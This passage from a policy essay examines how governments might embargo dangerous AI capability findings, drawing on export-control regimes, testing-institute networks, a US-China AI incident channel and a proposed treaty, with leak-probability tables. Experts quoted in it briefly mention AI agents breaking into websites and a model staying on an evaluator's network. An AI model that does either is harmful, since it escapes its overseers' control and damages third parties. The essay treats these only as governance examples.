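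Independent discovery is a bigger difficulty for AI. The agreement is designed for an inventor who takes her own secret application from one country to another, and it has no express rule for a second inventor who reaches the same idea alone. When a model is on general sale, many people may make the same finding independently. B would have to decide whether to silence a citizen who had received nothing from A and promised nothing to anyone. An AI version would also need an expiry date, because under the NATO rule a secret lasts until the first government releases it.

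### Common control lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 member states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. The members agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. The arrangement isn't a treaty, and each government writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Changes to the lists need every member's consent, so Russia can block them. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several other members have coordinated some new controls without it.

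The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and now includes 42 countries and the European Union, but not Russia or China. If one member refuses a licence, the others agree to consult it before approving essentially the same export. For AI findings, that rule would stop a company from asking one government after another until one let it send a dangerous method abroad.

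Neither group tries to control open publication. Their lists exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, much as American export rules do. Members can also interpret the same exemption differently, as the Netherlands and the United States, both members of the Australia Group, did with Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper.

In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry to their export control list on "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. They mainly wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls this the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software.

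The entry covered tools for creating, delivering and directing intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. A researcher who reports a security flaw often has to explain how to exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, it received more than 200 comments, many of them from security researchers and companies who objected. That year, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because it was unsure what the rules allowed.

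In December 2017, Wassenaar's members agreed to exempt responses to cyber incidents and communication with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating its repair. The American version of the controls took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original Wassenaar entry.

That is far too slow for a single finding, which someone else may reach within months. Governments could use a common list only for a broad category, such as software that automatically draws attack techniques out of a model. They would also need to write the exemption for warning defenders at the start, and the exemption would need to cover defenders who can protect themselves but can't fix the model.

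### Sharing among testing institutes

Government testing institutes have had an international network since 2024, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

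The new name fits the work fairly well, since members mostly compare ways of testing models. They met again in Seoul in 2026 to discuss the science of evaluation. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, which was about automated tests. NIST said in February 2026 that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the network.

No public treaty requires the network's members to keep each other's findings secret. An institute that wants to share a dangerous result has to rely on separate arrangements with particular partners, and it needs the developer's consent if it tested the model under a confidentiality agreement. The network could adopt a rule, commonly used by intelligence services, that recipients may not pass information on without the source's permission. AISI could then tell Japan's institute about a method without worrying that it would soon spread to the whole network.

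The network has some advantages for an embargo. Its members employ people who can judge a finding, and they expect to deal with each other for years, so losing access to future warnings would be a real penalty. Through Kenya's membership, Kenyan waterworks could get early warnings without depending on one foreign government. But an institute can share only what it can test. Both countries were members when the United States reportedly asked, in September 2026, for new models to be kept from AISI.

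### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. He kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, accepted the idea at a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September.

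The White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a separate communication channel for incidents (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the same two arrangements but calls the first the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing respected the American wording.

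The United States and China left the important terms of their AI incident channel open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share.

Bessent has suggested topics that come closer to capability findings. They include the possible spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). They could do that without revealing any particular model's test results.

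Most outside experts expect the channel to deal with events. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, gives the example of an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include unexpected behaviour during AI research, which might cover an evaluation that goes wrong. None of these clearly covers a successful test in which the model stays on the evaluator's network.

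Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, but only if it protects sensitive information.

The channel would be useful for warnings even if neither government ever used it to share methods. American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts that models could now attack a certain family of pumps, and name the patches to install. But neither government has promised to keep such a warning secret or to stop its own researchers from publishing.

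Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Three days later Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese account of the meeting, there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

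### A treaty with review before publication

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a much stricter model. A coalition of states would stop the development of more capable general AI, including by restricting research that contributes to it or that would make violations harder to detect. The coalition would begin with transparency measures to build confidence and work up to the full agreement. It would apply pressure first through diplomacy and economic sanctions.

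*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which Aaron Scher wrote the following year, examines how members could check compliance. The paper proposes a review before publication, which an international authority would carry out, perhaps with staff from several member states. Automated classifiers could speed up the checks.

The waterworks finding would probably pass this review, so negotiators would have to add a separate category for dangerous findings about existing models. They would also have to reconcile secrecy with another of Scher's measures, in which outside evaluators test models for unexplained improvements that might reveal forbidden research. The evaluators would struggle to do this if each government kept its capability findings to itself.

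A treaty body could find a forbidden paper by searching published work, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does with scientific literature on nuclear technology, but by then the paper is public. To prevent publication, inspectors would have to discover the research first, and AI research can be very hard to detect. About half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The waterworks researcher needs only a laptop and an account with the model's developer.

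Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on information from people. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and offering asylum to them and their families. He would also allow interviews with researchers and searches that an international judge approves. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a strong precedent because it lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, though. An accusation is politically risky, so a government would probably hesitate to make one over a single leaked paper.

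Review also creates a new way to learn secrets. If the reviewers come from rival states, every dangerous manuscript goes to the people its author might most want to keep it from. Scher describes software that checks computer code for violations and shows inspectors only the relevant conclusions, and something similar might work for papers. But the software would need a description of each embargoed finding to recognise a match. An author could then submit a series of guesses, and each one the authority blocked would be a clue that somebody had made that method work.

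The proposed conditions for ending the restrictions suit a halt to AI development better than an embargo on one result. They may include years of successful alignment research and strong controls on misuse. If a waterworks needs only three months to install a patch, an embargo to protect it shouldn't have to last until those conditions are met.

### Why a state might share, and why it might cheat

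Each state benefits when researchers in other countries withhold dangerous findings, but it has less to gain from restricting its own. Its researchers want credit for their discoveries, and its companies may want to advertise what their models can do. A government could therefore let its own researchers publish while relying on other countries to hold back. If enough governments did this, the embargo would collapse, even though all of them might have preferred to keep it.

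Sharing a finding in confidence has another cost, because the government that receives it can use it to attack. Suppose country A is deciding whether to tell country B about a method for finding holes in pump software. A gains from telling B if

$$b > qh + a$$

Here b is what A gains when B protects its systems and sends useful warnings in return, q is the probability that B uses the method against A, and h is the harm if it does. The last term, a, is the advantage A loses because it can no longer use the method secretly against B.

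This example sets b at 4, h at 20 and a at 1, in arbitrary units. If B is an ally with a 10 percent chance of misusing the method, A's expected losses are 3, which is less than b, so A should share. If B is a rival with a 50 percent chance, they are 11, and A should stay silent. With these values, A would tell B only if it thought the chance of misuse was below 15 percent. But a government with an ambitious hacking agency may set a at 3, in which case it wouldn't tell even the ally.

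The harm falls once A has repaired its pumps. If h drops to 4, the loss from telling the rival is only 3, and telling it becomes worthwhile. Governments therefore have a reason to warn their allies first and their rivals after the patch, which leaves people in the rival country exposed the longest.

A state also needs to know when another has broken its promise to honor an embargo. If the other state puts the finding to military use, it may leave no trace that the first state can connect to the finding. The first state can see when the finding is published, but can't easily tell whether it was leaked or discovered independently.

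The earlier secrecy example, with 50 readers who each have a 1 percent chance of leaking in 90 days and a rediscovery half-life of 120 days, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose B supplies ten of the readers, and anyone who rediscovers the method publishes it at once. If the method appears online during the embargo, there is about a 49 percent chance that one of the 50 readers leaked it, but only about a 10 percent chance that one of B's readers did. If A punished B every time a shared finding became public, A would be wrong about nine times out of ten. With a rediscovery half-life of 30 days, B would be responsible only about 4 percent of the time.

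A state that shares a finding can make leaks easier to trace by giving each country a slightly different text, perhaps with the prompts in a different order. It could then match a copy posted online to the country that received that version. However, a careful leaker can rewrite the method, and one government could frame another by leaking that country's version. A more practical penalty is to stop sharing with a partner after several suspicious cases, which doesn't require proof of any one breach.

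### One finding under two agreements

Suppose an American evaluator finds a method that gets several widely sold models to discover security holes in many makes of industrial pump, and she agrees to a 90-day embargo. The method could be shared within a club of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan, or under a treaty with 30 members, including China. In either case, two experts from each country would read it.

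The table uses the same 1 percent chance of a leak per reader. Under the club, the half-life for publication by an independent discoverer is 120 days. We assume the treaty stops half of those discoverers from publishing, which doubles the half-life to 240 days. The last row adds China to the club and keeps the same generous assumption.

| Agreement | Readers | Chance of no leak | Chance of no independent publication | Chance the method stays unpublished for 90 days |
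|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club of five | 10 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Treaty of 30, with China | 60 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Club of five plus China | 12 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The treaty does worse than the club because it has many more readers. Even if it stopped every independent author in the world, the chance of success would rise only to 0.55. Adding China alone looks much better because it brings just two more readers. It would offset the effect of those readers if it lengthened the half-life from 120 days to about 125.

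If a laboratory in Shanghai finds the same method on day 40, the club can't stop it from publishing, because the laboratory has signed no agreement. The members can only speed up their own repairs. If it publishes, Chinese waterworks learn of the danger at the same time as attackers, because the club didn't warn them.

Under the treaty, Chinese officials recognise the laboratory's manuscript and hold it until day 90. Chinese waterworks have been working on their defences since the first day, but a Chinese hacking unit may have had the method for just as long and could use it against foreign pumps before their owners install a patch. An American agency could do the same to Chinese pumps. The table counts only publication, so it could show a successful embargo while both governments were secretly exploiting the method.

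Under the treaty, governments could reduce that danger by sharing a list of affected pumps and the available patches, while the evaluator's own country kept the prompts. This would still help defenders in China, but it would weaken control over publication, because officials who don't know the method can't reliably recognise it in someone else's manuscript. States that distrust each other have to choose between early warning and control over publication. Early warning is probably more valuable to them, since another laboratory may write the withheld paper anyway.

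### Freedom to publish, and the countries left outside

Researchers have good reason to fear an agreement that lets one government's secrecy order bind authors everywhere. Scher warns that states could misuse his verification measures for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could damage work they did not intend to restrict. Under a rule like NATO's, members would have to respect an order without judging it. China or the United States could then demand silence about a flaw in one of its own country's models because the flaw was embarrassing. Allies in 1960 may have trusted each other enough to accept such a rule. A wider agreement would need a short list of subjects that orders may cover, an expiry date and a way for authors to appeal outside the country that issued the order.

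The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to share information "regardless of frontiers", but allows limits that are set out in law and necessary for national security. The US Constitution is a greater obstacle to an embargo agreement. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court made clear that a treaty can't override constitutional rights, so the United States could join an agreement and still be unable to stop a private researcher from publishing. Other members might then reasonably object to restricting their own authors.

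Countries outside an export-control group often object that its members use security as a pretext for keeping knowledge to themselves. Several developing countries have said this of the Australia Group for decades. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which gives its parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and scientific information for peaceful purposes. In 2021 China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution that made a similar argument. Yeni Şafak reports that China's foreign ministry also wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI.

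The UN would be a fairer place to decide who gets a warning, but it would struggle to keep a method secret. If two officials from each of its 193 member states read the method, and each had a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance that nobody leaked would be about 2 percent. Universal membership can work only if most governments receive advice on protecting themselves and never see the prompts. Scientists who need more could apply to an independent keeper such as IBBIS, which assesses applicants without requiring their governments to join anything.

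A small group of states could also warn outside governments directly, on the same day it warns its own waterworks or soon after. Some would leak the warning, and an attacker might learn that the method exists. But a government that learns of a danger to its water supply from the news has little reason to ask its own researchers to delay publishing their next finding.
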